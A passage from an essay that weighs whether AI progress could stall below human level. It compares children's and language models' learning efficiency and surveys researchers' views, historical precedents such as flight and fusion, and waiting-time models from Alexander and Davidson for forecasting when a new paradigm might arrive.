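If brains learn by better methods than current models do, a limit of the current paradigm becomes a more credible explanation for a stall. The evidence for better methods is clearest in language. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), whereas a 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words. At 1.3 tokens per word, Llama 3's training data contained about 11.5 trillion words, or about 115,000 times as many as the child heard.

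Estimates of the child's total vary. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts it below 100 million words by age 13, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million, and *Once Upon a Time* (2025) goes as high as a billion. Even a billion would leave a gap of more than 11,000-fold. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a child who hears 30,000 words a day would need about 821,000 years to hear the 9 trillion tokens used to train a small Llama 3.2 model.

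These ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability, because Llama 3 knows about far more subjects than any teenager. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, and people answer them, which is why *Reading Without a Reader* treats its own comparison as illustrative. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that comparing a model's tokens with a person's may mislead. These are good reasons to distrust the exact ratios, but children born blind learn to talk too, so sight, at least, can't be essential.

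It is fairer to give a model roughly what a child gets. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, did this for vocabulary. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of the child's age $t$:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

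If $\kappa$ is 1, each hour of listening adds as much evidence as the one before. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, a child who is 10% older has about 2.7 times the odds of using a given word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

Frank then trained models with the GPT-2 design on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Their $\kappa$ values clustered around 1, which means they learned at a steady rate, while children learn faster and faster from the same kind of language. He suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. His evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment on what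 causes the acceleration, and parents' reports partly measure how well children speak. Still, small measurement errors are unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

Model design also affects data efficiency. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, has found that the most promising gains come from changes to the architecture and the training objective, according to *Once Upon a Time*. Size also helps. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a model with 160 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 74% of the time after training on about 300 billion tokens, while a model with 410 million parameters reached 80.5%. Some of the gap may therefore close without a new paradigm.

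### What evolution supplied

A common objection to these comparisons is that evolution gave children a head start. This is partly right, but the genome limits how much evolution could have passed on. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits:

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bits} = 6.2 \times 10^9\ \text{bits} \approx 775\ \text{megabytes}.$$

At about four bytes per token, Llama 3's training text takes up 60 terabytes, over 75,000 times as much as the human genome. Storing a value for every synapse would take even more. Genes therefore can't contain a record of human experience or a list of the brain's connections, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

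However, 775 megabytes is plenty for a learning program. The code that defines a language model and its training procedure takes up far less. Evolution could have supplied a good learning rule, a useful initial layout and instincts about what deserves attention, and a new paradigm might provide the same kinds of things. So the objection mostly changes the explanation of where the brain's better method came from. It also makes the method look harder to find, since evolution tested its designs on an enormous number of animals.

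Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, doubts that inheritance fully explains how quickly people learn. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that evolution probably gave people a lot of help with vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already has excellent eyesight by then, and Sutskever remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough for driving. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Since people also learn these quickly and reliably, he thinks people may simply have "better machine learning, period."

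This argument is suggestive, though mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as reasoning about space and planning several steps ahead. Sutskever and Patel agree that models already beat the average person at mathematics and programming, but they claim that people are better at learning these skills. Learning ability is harder to measure than test performance.

### A lifetime of computation

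The comparison looks similar when it is made in computation instead of words. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure for the brain,

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^9\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known by July 2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 such lifetimes. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it marks as speculative, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 150 lifetimes. Developers often keep these numbers secret, so larger runs may already exist. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP, or a thousand lifetimes, before June 2027.

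If the central figure is right, a shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for why Grok 4 fell short of human level, which is evidence against a substrate limit. Suppose the forecaster thinks this result was a third as likely under a substrate limit as under either of the other two. Her probability then rises from 53% to 63% for a paradigm limit, falls from 24% to 9% for a substrate limit, and rises from 24% to 28% for a human engineering limit. The engineering figure rises because people may never discover the brain's better method, even if they know it exists.

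The calculation depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, Grok 4 had only five lifetimes' worth of computation, and at 10²¹ it had one two-thousandth of a lifetime. Sutskever himself warns that neurons may do more computing than people think. Like the earlier energy comparison, this one leaves out evolution and the years of experiments behind Grok 4.

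### Who expects a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, expects that language models will never reach the level of human groups that found and run large companies. He says that if he is right, the limit is specific to this class of algorithm, because if people can do these things, some algorithm must be able to. He calls the alternative brain-like AGI. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. People invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design, so he believes there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack.

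Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly takes them to what people already know and then leaves them there. Children can go further. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created a new sign language, which a language model trained on no grammatical text would never do. Byrnes also makes the extreme forecast that the right algorithm could reach human level by learning on a single gaming graphics card.

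Byrnes's case against language models is weaker than his case for an alternative, because he explicitly declines to argue in that piece for his belief that they cannot get all the way. Language models also go through reinforcement learning, so they no longer learn only by imitation. Byrnes concedes that nobody knows how the cortex works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars. The cortex therefore shows that an undiscovered method exists, but the long search leaves open the possibility of a limit on human engineering. Critics have replied that an early version of his paradigm would probably work alongside language models, so the change might be gradual.

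Sutskever, less specifically, complains that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one setting helps them too little in others. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and a person to one who does nearly as well after 100 hours and goes on to the better career. He regards human learning as "a proof that it can be done" by machines. He says companies spent 2020 to 2025 scaling up a known recipe, and that research now matters more again because another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything.

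Sutskever still has great faith in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks such as language models. One improvement he expects is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. Without one, a model that works through thousands of steps may get no feedback until the end. He thinks value functions would make training faster but wouldn't make anything new possible, so they would hardly count as a new paradigm. The principle that lets people generalise better than models would count, but he declined to describe his ideas about it.

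LeCun wants a clearer break from current methods. At Davos in January 2026, he argued that language models succeed because "language is easy", and that they can pass the bar exam but nobody has a domestic robot (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He blames the lack of a world model, which would let a system predict the consequences of its actions, and his new company is trying to learn such models from video. Hassabis thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be enough. He named gaps including learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory and planning.

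Many researchers had similar doubts in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers for a panel report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot, 76% of them thought that adding more computing power and data to current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder lists among the panel's reasons that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously and don't remember particular events the way people do. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, so people inside the leading companies had little influence on the result. The question was also only about scaling, so someone could agree with the majority and still expect ordinary improvements to language models to be enough.

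### The case that current methods will suffice

People who run the leading companies are more confident. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted at Davos in January 2026 that models would do all the work of software developers within a year and "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years.

Better evidence comes from what has happened since. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that models can now operate computers, work with people and other AI systems, and carry out research projects, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. NDTV's *OpenAI Scientist Warns Of Risks As AI Systems Become More Powerful* reports that he attributes much of the progress to training larger systems with more computing power. Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’* quotes him warning of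 "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". Together with the continued rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index, this is decent evidence that the methods were not exhausted in 2025.

The human brain doesn't show that current methods will reach human level, and the models in Hong's tests had not yet reached it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived" when GPT-6 Astra came out, but his company sells AI chips. Pachocki also has an interest in OpenAI's success, although he used his post to call for voluntary slowdowns, which seems at odds with that interest.

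Current methods might also lead to human-level AI indirectly, even if they never reach it themselves. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher in less than two years. If it succeeds, that system could look for whatever language models lack. Byrnes instead expects people to make the discovery, with language models remaining useful research tools, much like programming software and search engines.

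### Whether machines need the brain's methods

The brain's advantage in learning would matter less if machines could do without it. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that evolution produces complex and efficient designs by default, even where a simple and wasteful one would serve human purposes. Brains would look just as they do now even if a plain neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for those purposes.

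Evolution could not easily have produced the plain network. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would leave more time for a child to die from predators or accidents. Clever shortcuts were easier for evolution to find, because selection was already acting on millions of animals over millions of generations. Kokotajlo adds that much of the brain's complexity may serve to make people want what helps them reproduce, which an engineer doesn't need to copy.

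The fact that brains do something better is therefore weak evidence that AI will get stuck. Kokotajlo says that a critic has to show that machines need the ability and that developers won't soon find a way to supply it. His example is data efficiency. There is plenty of data for driving trucks or answering calls, but nobody can practise running a corporation millions of times, and a slow learner would make expensive mistakes while the world changed. If larger networks were still much less efficient than people, and decades of research had not helped, the gap could be a barrier. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it yet, because he made up its premises to be plausible and suspects that some are false.

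His argument works best while AI is still improving. He expects extra size and training to make up for a less refined design, so a developer who falls short can multiply both by ten and try again. If progress stalled even after developers had done this repeatedly, the brain's better ways of learning would become a much stronger clue to what was missing.

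## How long a stall could last

The existence of brains doesn't show how soon a machine could match them. Someone who fully accepts the argument could still expect a stall to last five years or five hundred. People have tried to reproduce other things that nature showed were possible, and some of these efforts took a couple of decades, others took a century, and some are still unfinished.

### Birds, bacteria and the Sun

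People have always known that heavier-than-air flight is possible, because they can watch birds. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley engraved a silver disc with the basic plan of an aeroplane that had fixed wings for lift, a tail for steering and a separate device to push it forward. The Wright brothers made the first controlled, powered flight in December 1903, 104 years later.

Kokotajlo thinks that the lack of good enough engines was mostly what delayed flight. He guessed that an engine's power-to-weight ratio was what mattered, and then had a research assistant collect figures on old engines. Engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew, and the Wrights' own engine was close to that level. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. His data have gaps, and a good engine was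 not enough by itself. Nine days before the Wrights succeeded, Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River, although its engine weighed about as much as theirs and was over four times as powerful. The Wrights had learned to control an aircraft by flying gliders, which Langley's team had not done. Still, two teams tried to fly in the same month, which supports Kokotajlo's point about the decade.

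Chemists took less time to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Plants need nitrogen and the air is full of it, but nitrogen gas hardly reacts with anything. In 1888 the German chemists Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth published evidence that peas and similar plants get nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria in their roots. Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in 1909, 21 years later, and the chemical company BASF opened a factory in 1913. The bacteria use an enzyme at ordinary temperatures and pressures, whereas the factory used an iron catalyst at around 500°C and about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Chemists still can't make fertiliser on an industrial scale under conditions as mild as those the bacteria need, but farmers all over the world depend on Haber's method.

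Fusion is the discouraging case. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that the Sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium. Weapons designers set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but 106 years after Eddington's suggestion there is still no commercial fusion power. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

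### What made the waits short or long

The Sun proved that fusion works, but it is a poor model for a power station. Its gravity holds the fuel together, which engineers couldn't copy because it takes the mass of a star. The Sun also burns its fuel slowly. A cubic metre of its core produces a few hundred watts, less than the same volume of living people, and the Sun is bright only because it is enormous. A useful reactor has to produce far more power per cubic metre, so designers aim for more than 100 million degrees, against about 15 million in the Sun's core.

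Flight and fertiliser didn't have this problem. Cheap tests also helped. The Wrights tried about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and BASF's chemists ran thousands of catalyst tests in small reactors, whereas a large fusion experiment can take decades and billions of dollars. Other people had also paid for the decades of work on petrol engines that made the Wrights' engine possible, because they wanted engines for other purposes.

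AI has so far looked more like flight. Video game players paid for much of the early development of GPUs, and a researcher can test an idea on a small model in hours. But a stall might come just as these advantages ran out. If new ideas worked on small models but failed on large ones, each serious test would need a training run that few organisations could afford, and AI research would start to resemble fusion research.

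Three famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the successes. In 1768 the Italian biologist Lazzaro Spallanzani reported that salamanders regrow lost legs. After 258 years, doctors still cannot make a person regrow a leg, and hardly anyone cites this example when arguing about what technology will soon achieve.

Counting unfinished cases makes the estimated wait much longer. The two finished cases, flight and nitrogen, took 62.5 years on average. If the chance of success is the same every year, the standard estimate of the average wait is the total number of years waited in all cases, finished or not, divided by the number of successes. Adding fusion gives (104 + 21 + 106)/2, or about 115 years, and adding salamanders as well gives nearly 245. The starting dates are also debatable. Leonardo da Vinci was drawing flying machines in the 1480s, and counting from then would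 make the wait for flight over 400 years.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) has a longer list, of 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Davidson warns that the list has the same bias and lowers his estimate to allow for it. Kokotajlo would like a systematic study of cases in which people tried to design something that already had a biological counterpart, to find out whether flight was typical. That study would be more useful here than any single precedent.

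### A formula for the wait

A waiting-time model uses how long people have already waited or tried to estimate the probability that an event will happen by each future date. It does not require a theory of what is missing, which makes it attractive for thinking about a stall, when nobody would have a working theory.

The blogger Scott Alexander used one in May 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is his reply to people who say that large language models will never reach human level, that AI therefore needs a new paradigm, and that the danger is therefore too remote to worry about. Alexander grants the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument and asks how long it would take to arrive. Transformers, the network design behind language models, appeared nine years earlier, in 2017. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, or 16 years earlier. He then applies Lindy's law,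 a rule of thumb on which the longer something has gone on, the longer it will probably continue. If $T$ is the number of years since the last comparable advance, the probability of waiting more than another $t$ years is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

Setting $t$ equal to $T$ gives 50%, so the median wait is as long as the time that has already passed.

| Last comparable advance | $T$ | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
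|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |

Alexander emphasises the short waits. He argues that someone who thinks AI needs another advance as big as deep learning should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within about five years, which is not reassuring. That figure follows from the formula, but anyone who relies on it must also accept a 10% chance that the advance will not have come by 2170, beyond the lifetime of everyone now alive. The distribution has such a long tail that the average wait is infinite.

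*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander's other Astral Codex Ten essay of that month, explains the intuition with two geysers. A walker who knows nothing about geysers learns from their signs that one last erupted 10 minutes ago and the other 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour seems likely at the first and very unlikely at the second, because arriving at the very end of a 100,000-year gap would be a strange coincidence.

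There is also a more formal derivation. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is constant over time, at some rate $\lambda$ per year that nobody knows, and treat every possible value of $\lambda$ as equally likely at the start. The probability of getting through $T$ years without a breakthrough is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so long waits count against high rates. Averaging over all the rates gives

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(T+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda} = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

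In this model, the forecaster learns from the long wait that breakthroughs were probably hard all along. They never become harder over time. Ord (2023) makes the general point in *The Lindy Effect* that the effect arises even when the rate is constant, as long as people are uncertain what it is.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the formula in 1993, before it was used in AI, and applied it to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species, among other things. He argued that an observer has no reason to think the present is a special moment, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between the beginning and the end of whatever is being observed. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that this reasoning works only for an observer who doesn't yet know the present age. Once the age is known, the forecast depends entirely on what the observer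 already believed about how long such things last. For example, if all geysers of a certain type erupted exactly every 20 minutes, a walker who knew this and learned that one had erupted 10 minutes ago would expect it to erupt again in 10 minutes, with no chance of a much longer wait.

In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves points out that if each of the 30 major-league teams had the same chance every year, the figure would have been 26%. The White Sox did win in 2005. One result proves little, but the 26% estimate is based on an obviously relevant fact, the number of teams, which Gott's rule left out. Caves accepts the rule only where there is no identifiable time scale.

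The formula may apply to paradigms in AI, since nobody knows how often they should appear, but forecasters do know other relevant things, such as how many people are working on the problem. A bigger difficulty is that the formula estimates when an advance as important as deep learning will arrive, and that advance might also stall below human level. With $T = 16$, there is an 82% chance of such an advance by 2100. If it had a 50% chance of being enough to reach human level, the probability of human-level AI by 2100 could be as low as 41%, though further paradigms might arrive in the meantime.

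### Why Alexander expects a shorter wait

Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper bound and expects faster progress than it predicts. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building bigger systems. They now have the data centres, so they could apply a new idea at full scale almost immediately. He also suspects the new idea may already exist. Companies have no reason to risk much money on alternatives while language models keep improving. If scaling stopped improving the models, he predicts "a few months of confusion" in which companies would try existing proposals until one worked.

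This could happen, but only if one of those proposals is good enough. An example from Alexander's own essay on sigmoids (S-shaped curves, which rise steeply and then level off) shows that it can take much longer. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each taking over as the one before reached its limits. Then it stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because, as Alexander understands it, nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop anything better. The record dates from 1976, so this stall has lasted 50 years. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane that didn't count for the record because it was dropped from a bomber, had flown twice as fast in 1967. The X-15 didn't end the stall, even though a rocket plane is much closer to a faster jet than a human brain is to a computer program.

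The demand for better AI is much stronger than the demand for faster jets, so the same cause is less likely to hold AI back for half a century. It still could if each improvement came to cost more than customers would pay.

In the sigmoid essay, Alexander mainly warns against predicting that a stall is about to begin. He gives the example of a Wharton team that fitted curves to data on AI capabilities in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown, but the next model came out well above their curve. He dates the scaling era from 2019, so the trend had lasted seven years, and the formula gives a 22% chance that it will change within the next two. This forecast only covers when a stall might start, and a stall that starts late could still last a long time.

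### Davidson's longer wait

Davidson rejects the reasoning that something that has lasted a certain number of years will probably last about as many more. He wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate when people will develop AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since heard only how much research was going on and that it hasn't yet produced AGI, and he asks what that person would reasonably believe.

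The simplest answer comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. The rule treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every chance between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After $n$ years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is $1/(n+2)$. This is nearly the same as Alexander's formula with time divided into years. The rule gives ridiculous odds before any research has begun, with a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

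Davidson's remedy is to base the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability, on experience with other difficult projects. He considers the goals of serious scientific fields the most relevant, and conservatively estimates that such a field has a 25% chance of success in its first 100 years, or about 1/300 in the first year. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. He derives an upper bound of 1/130 from the rarity of technologies that transform all of society. The expected number of big inventions per decade also sets an upper limit, since giving every ambitious project good odds would mean predicting far too many inventions. He settles on 1/300 as his central estimate, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and calls all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

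The chance then falls slowly as the failures accumulate. In his preferred version, a first-trial probability of $1/N$ becomes $1/(N+n)$ after $n$ years of failure. By 2026 there had been 70 such years, so 1/300 has become 1/370. The probability of no success in the 74 years to 2100 is

$$\frac{299+70}{299+70+74} = \frac{369}{443} \approx 83\%,$$

which leaves a 17% chance of success, against 82% from Alexander's formula with $T = 16$.

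Both results come from the same equation. Davidson's central estimate amounts to Alexander's formula with $T = 369$, which is the 70 years since 1956 plus 299 imaginary years of earlier failure. The imaginary years represent the difficulty that anyone should have expected from the start. Almost all of the disagreement therefore comes from those 299 years. At the ends of Davidson's range, the chance of success by 2100 would be 6% or 30%.

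Davidson and Alexander are also predicting different events. Davidson is predicting AGI, starting from nothing in 1956, while Alexander is predicting one more big advance beyond what AI can already do. Davidson deliberately ignores how capable AI has become, though he recognises that some people consider this the most important evidence. AI has improved enormously since he wrote, so 17% is probably too low as a forecast today. It would be more relevant thirty years into a stall, when the steep progress of the 2020s would no longer be much of a guide.

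He also concludes that seventy years of failure reduce the annual chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370, so the time already spent trying is a weak argument for a long further wait. Anyone who forecasts a very low chance must be relying mostly on the belief that the task was extremely hard to begin with.

### What the existence of brains changes

All these formulas assume that success comes eventually. To allow for a permanent ceiling, a forecaster can set aside a probability $q$ for "never" and apply the waiting-time model to the rest:

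$$P(\text{no success by 2100}) = q + (1-q)\,\frac{T}{T+74}.$$

Take $T = 16$, and assume for simplicity that the next big advance will be enough for human level. If success is possible, the chance that it hasn't come by 2100 is then 0.178. A forecaster who ignored brains might put 20% on "never", which makes the overall chance of no success by 2100 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.178, or 34%. If she then took brains into account and cut "never" to 2%, to allow for a limit on human engineering, the chance would fall to 19%.

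The existence proof has removed 15 percentage points, a large drop. Of the remaining 19%, only 2 points come from "never", and about 17 come from the long tail of the waiting-time model, which the evidence from brains does not shorten. Even if she reduced "never" to zero, the total would fall only to 18%.

Someone who already expects a long wait would change their forecast for this century much less after accepting the brain argument. With $T = 369$, as in Davidson's central estimate, the same change in the probability of "never" reduces the chance of no success by 2100 from 87% to 84%.

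Davidson tested how the probability of "never" changes as failures accumulate. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, an initial 20% had risen only to 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it had risen to 67%, because a long run of failures is stronger evidence for "never" when success was expected quickly. In the $T = 16$ example, a forecaster who reached 2100 with no success would have to raise "never" from 20% to 58%, or from 2% to 10%. The whole increase from 2% to 10% would have to come from the limits of human engineering.

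Davidson's central estimate gives a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, but part of that covers the possibility that AGI is so difficult that nobody will build it for many centuries. The human brain is evidence only against literal impossibility, so it would be a mistake to discard the whole 10%.

Engineers might also build AGI sooner because they can study brains. That would justify a higher first-trial probability for AGI than for a project with no natural example. But it is hard to say how much higher the probability should be, because Haber's success in fixing nitrogen owed little to the study of bacteria, and neuroscientists still don't know how the cortex learns. Some forecasts separately use the brain's computing power to estimate when AGI will arrive.

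### What a panel of forecasters expects

People who forecast AI use much more information than these formulas do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions). They estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming this happens, the year it will happen.

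The median expert put the probability that AGI arrives this century at 80%. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption. Multiplying the experts' two answers together gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and that chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

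| AGI, or the next big advance, by | Formula with $T = 16$ | Davidson's model, 1/300 | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 45% | 3% | 20% |
| 2050 | 60% | 6% | 40% |
| 2065 | 71% | 10% | 60% |
| 2100 | 82% | 17% | 80% |

The panel and the $T = 16$ formula give nearly the same figure for 2100, but this is probably a coincidence, because they spread the chance of a breakthrough differently over the years. Under the formula, a breakthrough is most likely next year and slightly less likely in each later year. Davidson admits that his own model has the same unrealistic feature. The panel sees little chance of a breakthrough at first and puts most of the probability in the middle of the century.

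The survey also set a very demanding standard for AGI: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The brain argument concerns a lower standard of human-level intelligence, which machines could reach earlier. The panel may also be too cautious. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

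None of the panel's forecasts assume a stall. If AI stopped improving in 2028, the panellists would presumably give later dates, but the survey doesn't show how much later. The experts' forecast leaves a 20% chance of no agreement by 2100, which covers causes such as a permanent ceiling, a war, or a panel that can't agree on what it is looking at.

### Choosing where to start the clock

A critic can object that Alexander's $T$ depends on what he chooses to count. His landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason at length in 2024. Starting from the last landmark gives a median wait of two years, and starting from the first gives about seventy. Others would add 1986, when researchers popularised backpropagation, the method that still trains nearly all neural networks.

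Alexander lets the sceptic choose the start date. He reads LeCun as objecting to language models but not to deep learning, so LeCun's start date is 2017. The AI critic Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, so his might be 2010. This is a reasonable reply to a particular sceptic, and it keeps $T$ between 9 and 16 for these two, who are among the best known. It doesn't help someone who has no idea what is missing, and most people would have no idea during a real stall.

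The choice would become even harder once a stall had begun. If AI stopped improving at the end of 2026 and was still stalled in 2036, counting from the start of the stall would give a median further wait of 10 years. Counting from the start of deep learning would give 26 years, and counting from the start of AI research would give 80. Davidson's central estimate would give 379. On the first morning of the stall, counting from its start would have implied that it would probably end by the next day. Davidson makes the same objection using the example of a new building. Nobody who learns that it has stood for a month concludes that it will probably stand for only one more, because people know that buildings last for decades, as hard research problems do.

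Davidson's own model has attracted a similar objection. A reader quoted in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* denies that it makes sense to speak of a "first trial" in AI research, let alone to give it a probability, and calls the method useless. The reader is right that AI research does not divide into separate trials. The work done in 1957, for example, was not a single attempt at AGI. But Davidson can choose a total probability first, such as 25% in a century, and work out the annual figure from that. Whether a trial lasts a year or a month then makes little difference. He still has to choose the total probability, and his evidence for it is thin.

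Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen try to predict when people will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires, a more modest goal than predicting the arrival of AGI itself. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they use a Pareto distribution, the family of long-tailed curves to which Alexander's formula belongs. Their approach suits a stall well because the first sign that a long stall was ending might be that researchers agreed on what was missing, and the remaining wait would then be much easier to estimate.

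### Harder ideas and more researchers

If researchers find the easy ideas first, the next paradigm should take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, and that the two effects roughly cancel, so advances continue at about the same rate. The field of AI has grown unusually fast, and AI systems have begun to contribute to the research.

Davidson builds both effects into one version of his model. He assumes that each 1% increase in the total amount of research ever done has the same chance of producing AGI. That increase takes only a handful of people in an early field but thousands in a mature one. As long as the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage, the total does too, and the 1% increases come at a constant rate. Because AI research is growing quickly, this version raises his central estimate of the chance of AGI by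 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in computing power raises it to 15%.

But this growth can't continue forever. Davidson starts from an estimate of 22,000 AI researchers and calculates that growth of 12.9% a year until 2100 would produce 360 million, about 5% of the world's present population. Once the number of researchers levels off, each further 1% takes longer than the one before. If a field's workforce had been growing by 11% a year and then stopped growing, the rate of progress in this model would halve within about ten years.

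This makes the tail extremely long. In Davidson's simple version, which counts only calendar years, there is a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years of effort. In the version that counts research, that chance is 56% if the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, and the chance of failure is still 41% after 1.2 million years. Nobody should take a million-year forecast literally, but this one does show that Alexander's reply holds only while the field keeps growing, and a long stall might stop that growth.

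Other people expect AGI very soon because the field is growing. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that if the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of them will live within the last doubling before it, so a typical person who wonders about the question should expect AI to be close. At a growth rate of 11% a year, the last doubling takes less than seven years. This argument has the weakness that Caves found in Gott's rule, because people who ask the question aren't randomly chosen observers and already know a good deal about where they are in the timeline. It would also apply to any fashionable subject, including a financial bubble, where exponentially growing interest usually precedes a crash.

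### AI winters

AI, or at least its funding, has stalled before, in periods researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government, which then cut its support for AI. American agencies also cut back in the 1970s. A second winter began in the late 1980s, when companies found that expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, were expensive to maintain and often failed outside a narrow area.

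Alexander's own list has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010, which includes both AI winters. Someone who applied his formula in 1983, 16 years into the gap, would have got a median date of 1999 for the next advance, which was 11 years too early, but also a 37% chance that it would take until 2010 or later.

Optimists reply that the causes of these winters no longer apply. Neural networks needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in the 1970s or 1980s. Once GPUs and large collections of labelled photographs became available, ideas that were decades old began to work. Today's companies have the chips, and their customers pay for the results.

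That is a good reason not to expect a repeat of the same winter, but the next stall would have its own cause. More chips might not fix it, since the industry has already used that remedy to end the last one. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader asks believers in rapid progress to compare their forecasts carefully with the many confident technological forecasts that failed. Another replies that fusion researchers mostly had unearned hope, whereas AI has a record of measurable gains and is clearly making progress.

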